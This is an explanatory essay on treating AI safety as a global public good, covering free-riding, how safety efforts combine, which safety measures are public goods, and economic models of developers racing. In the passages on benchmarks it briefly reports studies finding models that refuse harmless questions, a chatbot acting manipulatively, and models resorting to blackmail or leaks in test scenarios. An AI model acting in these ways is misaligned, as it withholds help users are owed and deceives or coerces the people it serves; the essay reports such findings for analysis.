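# AI Safety as a Global Public Good, and What That Means for Innovation Policy

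## What a public good is and what counts as an AI safety measure

In economics, a public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that the supplier can't practically stop anyone from using. Street lighting and national defence are the usual examples. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because people have little reason to pay for a benefit they will get anyway, so governments often step in with taxes or rules. A global public good, such as a stable climate, is one that benefits people in all or most countries.

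AI safety is the effort to lower the chance or size of harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it falls to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI models of their time. Several international groups of researchers and officials have described AI safety, or parts of it, as a global public good, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues recount in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. If those groups are right, this matters for innovation policy, which is government action that changes the amount, kind and speed of innovation through funding, intellectual property, standards, competition law or regulation.

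### Four kinds of goods

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. It is excludable if the supplier can keep out people who don't pay. Crossing these two properties gives four kinds of goods:

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| Non-excludable | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea | Public good: a street lamp |

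Paul Samuelson's 1954 definition rested on non-rivalry, though he usually gets the credit for this scheme. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* credits Richard Musgrave with first defining public goods by both properties together, in 1969, and traces the table to a 1973 textbook by Musgrave and Musgrave.

A good can move from one category in the table to another. A cinema is non-rival only until the seats run out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of radio, which was a public good when anyone with a receiver could listen, until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people. It also distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which any number of people can use at once, from a particular steam engine, which they can't. A patent makes the idea excludable for a while, and so does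 secrecy, so it matters whether an AI developer publishes what it learns.

Public goods are closely related to externalities, which are costs or benefits of an action that fall on people other than the one who acts. Factory smoke is a negative externality, and the light from a neighbour's street lamp is a positive one. Every public good creates positive externalities, because people who didn't pay for it also benefit. But not every positive externality comes from a public good. A beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, but that alone doesn't make pollination non-rival or impossible to withhold.

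### How much to supply, and why nobody pays

Samuelson's 1954 paper also contains the standard test of how much of a public good to supply. Keep adding to it until everyone's marginal benefits (what each person gains from a little more of the good) sum to the marginal cost (what that little more costs to make). For n people:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

The sum on the left distinguishes public goods from private ones. A loaf of bread has to be worth its cost to the one person who eats it. A street lamp lights the road for every household on the street, so it is worth putting up if their combined benefits cover the cost, even when no single household's benefit does. In terms of demand curves, as Bergstrom (2002) explains in *Allocation and Distribution*, economists add up quantities for private goods and values for public ones.

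Suppose five AI developers could buy safety studies that cost $10 million each. The first study would save each developer $4 million, perhaps by preventing accidents. The second would save each of them $3 million and the third $1 million. As a group, they would save $20 million, $15 million and $5 million, so they should buy only the first two studies.

The condition is hard to apply. People who expect to be charged in proportion to the benefit they report have a reason to understate it. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. In a two-person example of Bergstrom's, the efficient amount of the public good ranges from half to two thirds of total wealth, depending on which person gets the private goods. This matters for a good with worldwide benefits, because a test based on willingness to pay gives little weight to people with little money.

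Now take only the first study, which costs $10 million and is worth $20 million to the five developers together. No developer will pay for it alone, since that means spending $10 million to save $4 million. Suppose instead that whoever signs up splits the bill, and that everyone gets to use the results:

| Developers who pay | Net gain of each payer | Gain of each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 |
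| 1 | −$6 million | $4 million |
| 2 | −$1 million | $4 million |
| 3 | $0.7 million | $4 million |
| 4 | $1.5 million | $4 million |
| 5 | $2 million | – |

Whatever the other four do, a developer does better by staying out. If all four of the others are paying, dropping out raises its gain from $2 million to $4 million. If none of them is, staying out saves it from a $6 million loss. All five reason the same way, nobody pays, and the group forgoes a surplus of $10 million. (Game theorists will recognise a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off than they could have been.)

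A developer that stays out and uses the results anyway is free-riding, which means benefiting from a good that others pay for while contributing little or nothing. Three developers could still gain more than they spend by paying for the study themselves, but they would then have a free-rider problem of their own. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that such subgroups can't punish the outsiders by cancelling the project without hurting themselves.

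But signing becomes the better choice if the contract takes effect only when all five developers sign, because a developer that refuses then gets nothing instead of $4 million. A vote on whether everyone must pay works in a similar way, because either everyone contributes and the good is provided, or it isn't provided.

All of this assumes that the developers care only about their own gains. Musgrave gave what Desmarais-Tremblay considers the first clear account in English of the free-riding argument in 1939, but he thought it was about as unrealistic to assume pure selfishness as pure altruism.

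### When one actor gains enough to pay alone

If one developer, say one with far more customers to lose, saved $12 million from the first study instead of $4 million, it would pay the whole $10 million even if nobody else contributed, because it would still gain $2 million on balance. The other four would each save $4 million without contributing. Economists call a group with such a member a privileged group, a term from *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965).

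A privileged group gets some of the good, but usually not enough. Suppose a second study would save the large developer $9 million and the others $3 million each, as before. The study would bring $21 million in benefits at a cost of $10 million, but the large developer would lose $1 million by buying it alone, so the group stops at one study when two would be worth having. Olson explained that a member who pays receives only part of the benefit and therefore stops buying too early. The small members, who already have the first study for free, have even less reason to contribute. Olson described this as the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested it could help explain why large countries bear a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

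Olson also concluded that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interests. This part of the theory has held up less well. Oliver and Marwell (1988) argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that it is right only when the cost of the good grows with the number of users. If a university department has to buy another computer terminal for each new member, each person's contribution counts for less as the department grows. With a non-rival good, the number of other beneficiaries doesn't affect anyone's decision to pay, but a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom paying alone is worthwhile. If one person in a hundred is willing and able to pay, a group of 10 has about a 10% chance of including such a person, a group of 100 has about a 60% chance, and a group of 1,000 is practically certain to include one.

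Olson's worry is still partly justified. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian models a group of identical members whose efforts add together. As the group grows, the total effort they volunteer stays the same while the ideal amount rises, so the shortfall widens. The number of people who would benefit from an AI safety measure is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone will pay for it. Comparing the measure's cost with the largest single beneficiary's gain is more useful.

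### How separate efforts add up

In the examples so far, one sum of money bought the whole good. Often several actors each put in some effort, and the result depends on how those efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules. Take three actors whose efforts are 2, 5 and 9:

- With a summation good, supply is the sum of all efforts, which is 16.
- With a weakest-link good, supply is the smallest effort, which is 2.
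- With a best-shot good, supply is the largest effort, which is 9.

Varian imagines a city under attack. If the strength of its single wall depends on the total work of all the builders, each builder's work adds to the city's protection. If the attackers will climb over the wall at its lowest point, the protection depends on the height of that point. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

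With a summation good, a unit of effort counts the same whoever supplies it, so ideally the work goes to whoever can do it at the lowest cost. That may not happen if actors decide for themselves how much to contribute. In Varian's model, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free-ride, but that actor may not have the lowest cost.

With a weakest-link good, only the actor at 2 can increase the supply. Raising its contribution to 3 increases supply by half, while raising the 9 to 20 adds nothing. If the weakest actor can't or won't do more, the others have to help it or press it to. Free-riding is less tempting than with a summation good, because an actor that does less reduces the supply for itself too, and Hirshleifer found that undersupply tends to be milder. But in the same model, nobody gains by doing more than the others, so a whole group can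 get stuck at a low level of effort, or at zero. Varian adds that when costs differ, the actor with the highest costs sets the level for everyone, and each new member might have even higher costs.

With a best-shot good, the actor at 9 determines the level of supply, and the efforts of 2 and 5 add nothing. One capable actor must act, and the others do more good by helping to pay than by making weaker attempts. Hirshleifer found undersupply to be worse in this case than with a summation good. The political economist Scott Barrett, whose scheme for global public goods Grace (2016) applies to AI in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, classes asteroid defence as a best-shot good that some country will probably supply. For asteroid defence, countries form a privileged group, meaning that at least one country's own gain exceeds the whole cost. This is compatible with Hirshleifer's result, which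 concerns how far supply falls below the ideal. A country that pays for its own protection can still supply less than would be best for the world as a whole.

Barrett's scheme also has a category for goods that countries provide by not doing something, such as nuclear non-proliferation. Mutual restraint of this kind needs no shared budget, but agreements are hard to enforce because every country capable of the act must refrain, including those that would gain by going ahead.

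### What counts as an AI safety measure

Blomquist and colleagues take AI safety to cover the measures and mechanisms that aim to prevent accidents, misuse or other harmful consequences from AI systems. One large part of it is alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Alignment isn't the whole of safety, since a system that does exactly what its user wants can do great harm if the user is malicious. Six kinds of measure matter most for the economics:

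- Research findings, meaning knowledge of how models work and how they fail. Interpretability research, for instance, examines the computations inside a model, and robustness research looks for ways to keep it reliable under unusual or hostile inputs.
- Testing tools, such as software and sets of test questions that show whether a model has a dangerous ability or misbehaves under pressure.
- Safeguards inside a model, such as training that makes it refuse to help with a weapon, or built-in filters on what it takes in and puts out.
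- Standards, which are written rules or methods for building, testing and documenting AI systems. Some are voluntary and some have the force of law.
- Incident reports, in which a developer or user tells others about an accident, a misuse or a near miss.
- Restraint in speed, or pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Its main cost is what the developer gives up, such as earlier revenue and perhaps a lead over its competitors.

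The same piece of work can fall under several of these headings. A developer that discovers how to make models refuse dangerous requests more reliably has a research finding, which it can publish or keep to itself. When it trains its own model that way, it has a safeguard that protects people only from that model. If a regulator then requires every developer to use the technique, it becomes part of a standard, and how much protection it gives may depend on the developer that applies it worst.

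## Which AI safety measures are public goods

Only some AI safety measures are global public goods, and people who call AI safety a global public good haven't always had the same measures in mind.

### How the claim developed

An essay on the blog of the research group AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's scheme to friendly AI, meaning a system far more capable than humans that is safe and serves all of humanity. The essay imagined a future in which governments lead AI development, and divided the good into parts. Solving the technical problem of controlling such a system is a best-shot good, like asteroid defence, so some country would probably make a serious attempt. Keeping any one country or faction from taking all the benefits requires mutual restraint, like nuclear non-proliferation. Countries that fear a rival will take all the benefits may race to build the system first and skimp on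 safety, which would undermine the technical work too.

The phrase "global public good" spread in discussions of AI safety in 2024. A Shanghai Jiao Tong University working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, was released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. In September, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among them. In a joint statement, which Gardels reprints at length in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists asked the world to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". They wanted states to agree on emergency preparations, and frontier developers to show their own governments that their systems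 won't cross agreed red lines. They also wanted independent funds for safety and verification research, which would eventually grow to a third of AI research and development.

In the same month, 21 AI researchers and policy specialists signed the Manhattan Declaration on scientific understanding of AI, and a United Nations advisory body published *Governing AI for Humanity*. In March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues compared the four texts and found that each group was describing a different good. The Venice scientists meant safety protocols and ways of verifying that developers follow them, the Manhattan signatories meant scientific knowledge about AI, and the Shanghai researchers meant the capacity to govern AI. The UN body named several goods, including pooled knowledge, institutions and infrastructure for countries that lack them.

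The Manhattan signatories also wanted to promote AI itself as a global public good. This is a separate and weaker claim, because the owner of an AI system can cut off anyone who doesn't pay, and governments can stop exports. Blomquist and colleagues point to US moves in January 2025 to restrict the international transfer of AI technology, which could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". They list seven accounts of the good without settling on one, and propose a research agenda. Three of the seven came from workshop participants.

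### Testing the measures one by one

A low risk of global catastrophe is the clearest example of a public good. Everyone benefits if the catastrophe doesn't happen, including people in countries that spent nothing on preventing it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's.

How separate efforts combine to keep risk low depends on the kind of harm. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of accidentally causing a global catastrophe. The world's risk is then about 4.9% a year. If any one of them halves its own risk, the total falls to about 4.4%, so accident prevention is close to a summation good. But attackers who want help with a weapon can try all five models and use the one with the weakest safeguards, so protection against misuse is a weakest-link good.

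Blomquist and colleagues apply the weakest-link label to unsafe development in general, because unsafe work anywhere can endanger everyone. The label doesn't quite fit accidents, but one careless developer can still outweigh the others' efforts. If four of the five developers each cut their risk to 0.1% while the fifth lets its risk rise to 5%, the total is 5.4%, nearly all of it from the fifth.

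Anyone can read a published safety research finding, and reading it doesn't use it up. A single discovery is a best-shot good, because a second laboratory adds little by repeating it. A whole field of findings is closer to a summation good. Some people are still excluded after publication, because the expertise to apply safety research is concentrated in a few institutions. Access to models also matters, since a paper on how to inspect the inside of a frontier model is of limited use to someone without one.

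A secret finding is also non-rival, but its owner can exclude others, which makes it a club good, perhaps with only one member. Blomquist and colleagues expect such secrets to leak into general practice eventually, since AI researchers traditionally publish early and openly. Until then, other developers can't use the finding, and when their models fail as a result, the failures can harm people who had no say in the matter.

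Safeguards inside one company's model protect both its customers and bystanders. The company can charge customers for a model that doesn't leak their data or give them dangerous advice, but it can't charge a city's residents for blocking requests to help plan an attack on them. The same safeguard can therefore be a club good for customers and a public good for bystanders.

**Standards.** The text of a standard costs almost nothing to copy. Barrett classes standards, such as those for measuring time and building oil tankers, as coordination goods, whose supply depends on countries all doing the same thing. Once enough countries join, the rest have good reason to follow, and enforcement isn't much of a problem. A shared vocabulary for AI incidents would probably work this way, but a burdensome safety requirement wouldn't, because each developer does best if its competitors comply and it doesn't.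 Blomquist and colleagues treat the development of standards as a summation good, and warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move their work to places with lighter rules. If developers can do that easily, the protection depends on the most lenient country, so compliance is closer to a weakest-link good.

**Testing capacity.** Skilled testers, computer chips and access to unreleased models are ordinary private goods. A team that spends March testing one company's model can't spend that month testing another's. By contrast, any number of developers can run copies of the same testing software.

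Publishing a set of safety test questions can spoil it for everyone, because the questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well without being any safer. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes that a public body controlling access to training data keep important test questions out of it. Without such a filter, a small club of testers who keep the questions to themselves may serve the public better than publication would.

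**Incident reports and crisis plans.** A report of an accident helps every developer that reads it, but the developer that had the accident can withhold the report. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the capacity to respond to AI crises has the structure of a public good. Many people share the benefits, while the costs fall on whoever slows development, narrows deployment or pays for standby capacity. That pattern is typical of public goods but doesn't define them, and some of the capacity is rival, since an emergency team can't be in two places at once. Mengesha also proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their crisis plans in advance. If only the participants can read the plans, the registry is a club good.

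The table adds pacing, which is a case of mutual restraint.

| Measure | Rival? | Can outsiders be excluded? | How efforts combine | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of global catastrophe | No: safety for one person leaves as much for others | No: a catastrophe that doesn't happen spares everyone | Summation for accidents, weakest-link for misuse | Global public good |
| Published findings | No: any number of people can use an idea | No, though some lack the skills or chips to apply them | Best-shot for one discovery, summation for a field | Public good |
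| Secret findings | No | Yes, until they leak or someone rediscovers them | Best-shot, among those with access | Club good |
| Safeguards in one company's model | No, for the most part | Customers yes, bystanders no | Weakest-link if attackers can switch models | Club good for customers, public good for bystanders |
| Text of a standard | No | Only if its publisher charges for it | Coordination | Usually a public good |
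| Compliance with a costly standard | No: everyone shares the protection | No | Weakest-link if developers can move | Public good that each developer pays for privately |
| Testers, chips and access to models | Yes: each test ties them up | Yes | Summation | Private good |
| Test questions | Partly: they lose value once models train on them | Yes, until publication | Summation | Club good or short-lived public good |
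| Incident reports | No | Yes, until someone shares them | Summation | Club good or public good |
| Pacing | No: everyone shares the lower risk | No | Mutual restraint | Public good |

### The outcome and the means of producing it

The first row of the table lists an outcome, and the other rows list means of achieving it. The four international texts disagree mostly about the means. Confusing the outcome with the means leads to bad arguments about both.

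The fact that safety is a public good doesn't mean that everything that goes into it should be free and open. A flood barrier protects everyone in the valley, but the town still buys the concrete at the market price. A government can likewise pay a company to test a model, keep the test questions secret, and still give the public the benefit of a safer model. Blomquist and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that computing power, funding and talent are rival and excludable, while the knowledge that comes out of safety research often isn't.

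Companies sell safety tests, but that doesn't mean the market will supply enough of them. As Olson's argument implies, a developer will buy too few unless the law makes it pay for the harm its systems cause, because otherwise it has no financial reason to consider the losses that testing prevents for everyone else.

### Safety that customers pay for

Some of a safety measure's effects are good for business, but Chan and colleagues argue that safety is also a public good, because people don't have to pay to benefit from it and there is no limit to how many can benefit. They define safe AI systems broadly, as systems that people can steer and that inhibit clear misuse, such as political violence. Training data that make models safer, such as records of which answers human raters find less harmful, are expensive to collect, so each developer has a reason to leave the job to others and spend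 its time winning customers.

The two halves of the definition differ economically because a developer can charge customers for a system they can steer, but can't charge bystanders for protection from its misuse. Suppose a $6 million data set makes a model better at following instructions and less useful to criminals. Customers would pay $7 million more for the improved model, and bystanders would gain $20 million from the reduction in crime. The developer buys the data and makes $1 million. If customers would pay only $2 million more, the developer would lose $4 million and so doesn't buy the data, even though they are worth $22 million to society. Bystanders would gain the same amount from the data in either case, so the developer's decision depends on how much of the benefit customers notice and pay for.

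Free-riding also depends on who can access the data. Secrecy stops competitors from copying a developer's data set, but it doesn't solve the externality problem, because the developer still buys too little data if most of the benefit goes to bystanders. Publishing the data would let other developers make their models safer too, but it would also reduce what the first developer can charge for being ahead. Chan and colleagues therefore want their proposed public body to fund safety-enhancing data, or collect it with partners, and make it available to all.

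They acknowledge that nobody knew how much customers care about safety, which is the weak point in their argument. They think it plausible that people will keep using a product that enables misuse as long as it remains useful. They cite Microsoft's search engine chatbot, which behaved aggressively and manipulatively, as an example of corner-cutting. But customers notice that sort of failure, whereas they may never hear about a model helping a stranger plan an attack.

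Customers may even dislike some safeguards. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones that look suspicious. A customer whose harmless question is refused goes without an answer to protect someone else. Where that happens, the safeguard has negative private value, and competition for customers pushes developers to weaken it.

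### Safety that also makes models more capable

Safety-capability entanglement means that some safety work also makes models more capable, or requires capable models. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability research, which can help people oversee a model and also build a more powerful one. They consider some work fairly easy to separate from capability, such as incident protocols, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content. Alignment research and reliability improvements are harder to separate.

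A safety finding that also improves the product earns money for its discoverer, so companies have more reason to look for it, but also more reason to keep it secret. Governments also have more reason to keep it from rival countries. Such entangled safety research may therefore be better funded than other safety research but reach fewer people.

It also makes "safetywashing" possible, which means presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how much room there was for this. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering such things as mathematics, medicine and common sense. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the single scale along which the models differed most. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, and each model's place on it became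 its capability score. Finally, they compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are the same, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. These are some of the results:

| What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers questions about long texts correctly (QuALITY, a benchmark for research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
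| Recognises everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Gives answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treats demographic groups alike in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resists human-written prompts meant to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion back (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

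For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. A developer could improve its scores on those just by training a bigger model.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The result on weapons is close to true by definition, because a model that is better at biology is also better at dangerous biology. The correlations also show whether more capable models score as safer, not whether safety research makes models more capable. A new safety technique could make models more capable even if its benchmark has no correlation with capability.

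Later tests support part of the finding. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse. One widely reported measure of bias correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024. But tests that used the same scoring method also tended to correlate, whatever they were supposed to measure, so some of these correlations may reflect test design more than safety.

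Tests of what models do when they act for a user give different results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more knowledge were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (knowledge had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding them). Knowledge had almost no relation to resisting attempts to bypass safeguards (0.08). With about 40 models, the two safety correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous abilities, the correlation between general capability and safety was only about 0.10.

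Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. The groups were small and the study can't show causes, but the result is what we would expect if safe behaviour depends partly on how much work a company puts into it.

The evidence suggests that greater capability brings greater safety in some areas, such as factual accuracy and knowledge of moral rules, but not in others, such as sycophancy and dangerous knowledge. In the first group, competition between developers should supply safety as a by-product, leaving little for governments to fund. Public money for safety research will probably do more good in the second group. Ren and colleagues similarly advise researchers to work on problems that bigger models won't solve.

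### Objections to the public-good framing

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could make it everyone's responsibility, when people can now reasonably hold a few leading developers and governments responsible. It seems fair to ask every country to contribute to asteroid defence, for example, because nobody made the asteroid, whereas frontier developers create the hazard from AI and profit from doing so.

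But the economic definition doesn't settle who should pay. Clean air is a public good, but governments still make factories fit filters. The Venice scientists likewise put the burden of proof on frontier developers. Blomquist and colleagues add that safety rules have often started at the national level. The United States tightened its nuclear safety after the Three Mile Island accident, and those improvements later contributed to international standards. A national regulator can also hold a particular company responsible, which a global declaration can't do. The objection does hold against declarations that call for collective action without saying who must do what.

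Another complaint is that the public-good framing turns a question of justice into one of market failure. Critics say it treats the state as a fixer of markets and draws attention away from unequal access and power. Blomquist and colleagues trace this complaint partly to disputes over COVID-19 vaccines, which show the problem well, since the world could produce the right number of doses and still send most of them to rich countries first. Samuelson's test has a related flaw, because it gives less weight to the poor.

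This objection is right about what the economics leaves out. A theory of undersupply can explain why there is too little safety research, but it can't settle whose lives developers are allowed to put at risk, or whether those people should have a vote. The objection is a less convincing reason to drop the framing, because even if everyone has a right to protection from dangerous AI, somebody has to pay for it, and the temptation to let others pay remains.

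Some also worry that safety requirements will hold back poorer countries, which did little to create the risk. The same dispute arose over climate change and led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the UN climate convention. One answer is that safe AI will eventually make every country richer. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that developing countries can rely on this promise, since they could miss out on both the early benefits and a say in the rules.

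A more persuasive argument is that the requirements needn't fall on those countries. The Venice scientists proposed only limited testing for models below certain thresholds of dangerous capability, which should exempt a small model that advises farmers. Where safety is a weakest-link good, rich countries also have a selfish reason to pay for better safeguards in poor ones. But the countries with the most advanced AI will have the most influence over where the thresholds are set. Blomquist and colleagues cite the Paris climate talks, where powerful states weakened binding measures that mattered most to small and vulnerable ones.

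(They also raise the possibility that a duty to share safety advances would discourage companies from investing in them.)

### Externality, commons or national security?

AI risk can also be described as a negative externality. Much of the time this is the same idea, since reducing a harm that falls on everyone supplies a public good. But the two descriptions suggest different policies. Calling safety a public good treats a developer's safety work as a contribution that others should perhaps help pay for, while calling danger an externality treats the developer as harming others, which makes taxes or liability the natural remedies. The externality description better suits hazards from a company's own models, including the hazard externality that comes from developing them too fast. It suits research less well, because a laboratory that never studies interpretability has failed to provide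 something useful but hasn't imposed a harm on others.

A second alternative is to call AI safety a global commons. The word usually refers to common-pool goods such as fish stocks, where the danger is overuse. Safety knowledge doesn't run out with use, so it is a public good, or a club good if access is restricted. The term "commons" fits online information somewhat better. Chan and colleagues describe how AI models learn from websites, forums and artists' work, and may then flood the internet with poor material and draw away the visitors and income that keep contributors going. The term would also fit a global limit on risk. If governments agreed on a maximum acceptable yearly chance of catastrophe, each developer would use up part of that allowance, as each boat uses up part of a fish stock, and quotas would make sense.

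Treating AI safety as a matter of national security can bring it more attention and money. Blomquist and colleagues think it may also narrow the range of risks that governments consider and make international cooperation harder. A government that thinks this way wants safety for its own country and perhaps its allies, and sees a reason to keep secret any finding that also makes models more capable. It might spend more on safety research and publish less of it. Other countries would still benefit if the research prevented a global accident in that country's laboratories, but they couldn't use the unpublished findings to prevent accidents in their own.

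## Models of why competing developers and countries supply too little safety

Models of AI competition usually start from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. Disaster becomes more likely when the teams care more about beating each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about each other's abilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to give up safety than one that can only guess.

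### Why racing is more than free-riding

The five free-riding developers in the earlier example would have used a safety study that a government paid for. A developer in a race has another reason to neglect safety. If it spends six more months testing a model, a competitor may take its customers, even if a government pays for every test.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, puts both motives into one model. Two or more players develop versions of the same risky technology, and each decides how far to loosen the restrictions on it. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point it destroys everyone. If that doesn't happen, the players compete for a prize. Player i's expected payoff is

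Uᵢ = [1 − F(x_max)] × pᵢ × πᵢ − F(x_max)

Here xᵢ is how far player i loosens the restrictions, x_max is the loosest choice any player makes, and F(x_max) is the resulting probability of catastrophe. Each player loses 1 in a catastrophe, and the prize is worth πᵢ to player i. Player i wins with probability pᵢ = xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + … + xₙ^α), where a higher α makes a small advantage more decisive.

The risk depends only on the least careful player, so safety is a weakest-link good. A more careful player gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, and therefore loosens its restrictions too. In equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice, all players have the same restrictions, and the player most eager to win determines how strict these can be.

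Polborn shows that competition can overturn Hirshleifer's result that undersupply tends to be mild for weakest-link goods. If a small technological advantage is nearly certain to decide who wins, all players drop every restriction, even when the prize is tiny compared with the damage from a catastrophe. Because restraint has no direct cost in this model, there is no expense for a subsidy to cover.

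### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

Safety work takes chips that a developer could otherwise use to move faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this trade-off. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe. The first firm to build AGI gains a great deal if no catastrophe follows, but a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one caused it.

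If a firm has no rivals, moving faster only gets it AGI sooner. If it has rivals, moving faster also makes it more likely to win the prize before they do. So when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms together put more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

If enough firms are competing to build AGI, they keep racing even though winning has a negative expected value. Suppose that winning is worth $100 billion to a firm, that a catastrophe would cost it $1,000 billion, and that any AGI has a 15% chance of causing one. The expected value of winning is then 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000, or −$65 billion. But if a rival wins, the firm gets no prize and still faces the 15% chance of catastrophe, for an expected value of −$150 billion. A firm that expects somebody to build AGI would therefore rather build it itself,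 although every firm would be better off if nobody built it.

In a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda explains that firms keep racing because staying out of the market wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe. The result depends on that assumption, since a firm that could stop the race by withdrawing would have no reason to carry on.

Success has a negative expected value when the number of firms exceeds a critical level. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical level, it also makes AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, but above that level it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few developers.

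Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can help in some circumstances, as can a cautious public project that competes with the private ones. A believable promise by one firm to go slower can also help, since its rivals then slow down. The model also suggests that firms may be sincere when they ask for regulation they wouldn't adopt alone, because a rule for everyone wouldn't make them fall behind their rivals.

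### How much of the speed comes from the contest

A developer may go too fast because much of the danger falls on others, or because it wants to come first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two causes and gives illustrative numbers for each.

The model has three frontier developers in a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research throughout the period. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. At the end, one developer wins a commercial prize, but each also has a business that is valuable without it. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning, and a year's head start makes it 2.5 times as likely to win as a given rival. A catastrophe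 at any one developer destroys the prize and all three businesses.

The danger at any moment is the hazard λ, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and dF/dt is how fast it rises. h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and k(F) is the danger of each step up to a stronger and less familiar one. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A slower takeoff lengthens exposure to each model but leaves more time for safety research before stronger ones arrive. In Gan's baseline, a year of that research cuts the later hazard by almost two thirds, so delay lowers the overall risk.

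Delay also costs developers something, so they accept another month of it only if it removes enough hazard. Gan compares what they demand when they race with what they would demand under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competing developer at once. Under the common rule, a month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole takeoff) by at least 0.0025, which compensates for getting the profits a month later. A racing developer demands a reduction of

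r + (N − 1) × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.0025 + 0.005 + 0.075

or about 0.083, which is 33 times as much. N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The 0.005 is the hazard externality. With three developers, each bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The 0.075 comes from the contest, because a month's delay also hands some of the developer's chance of winning to its rivals.

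| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

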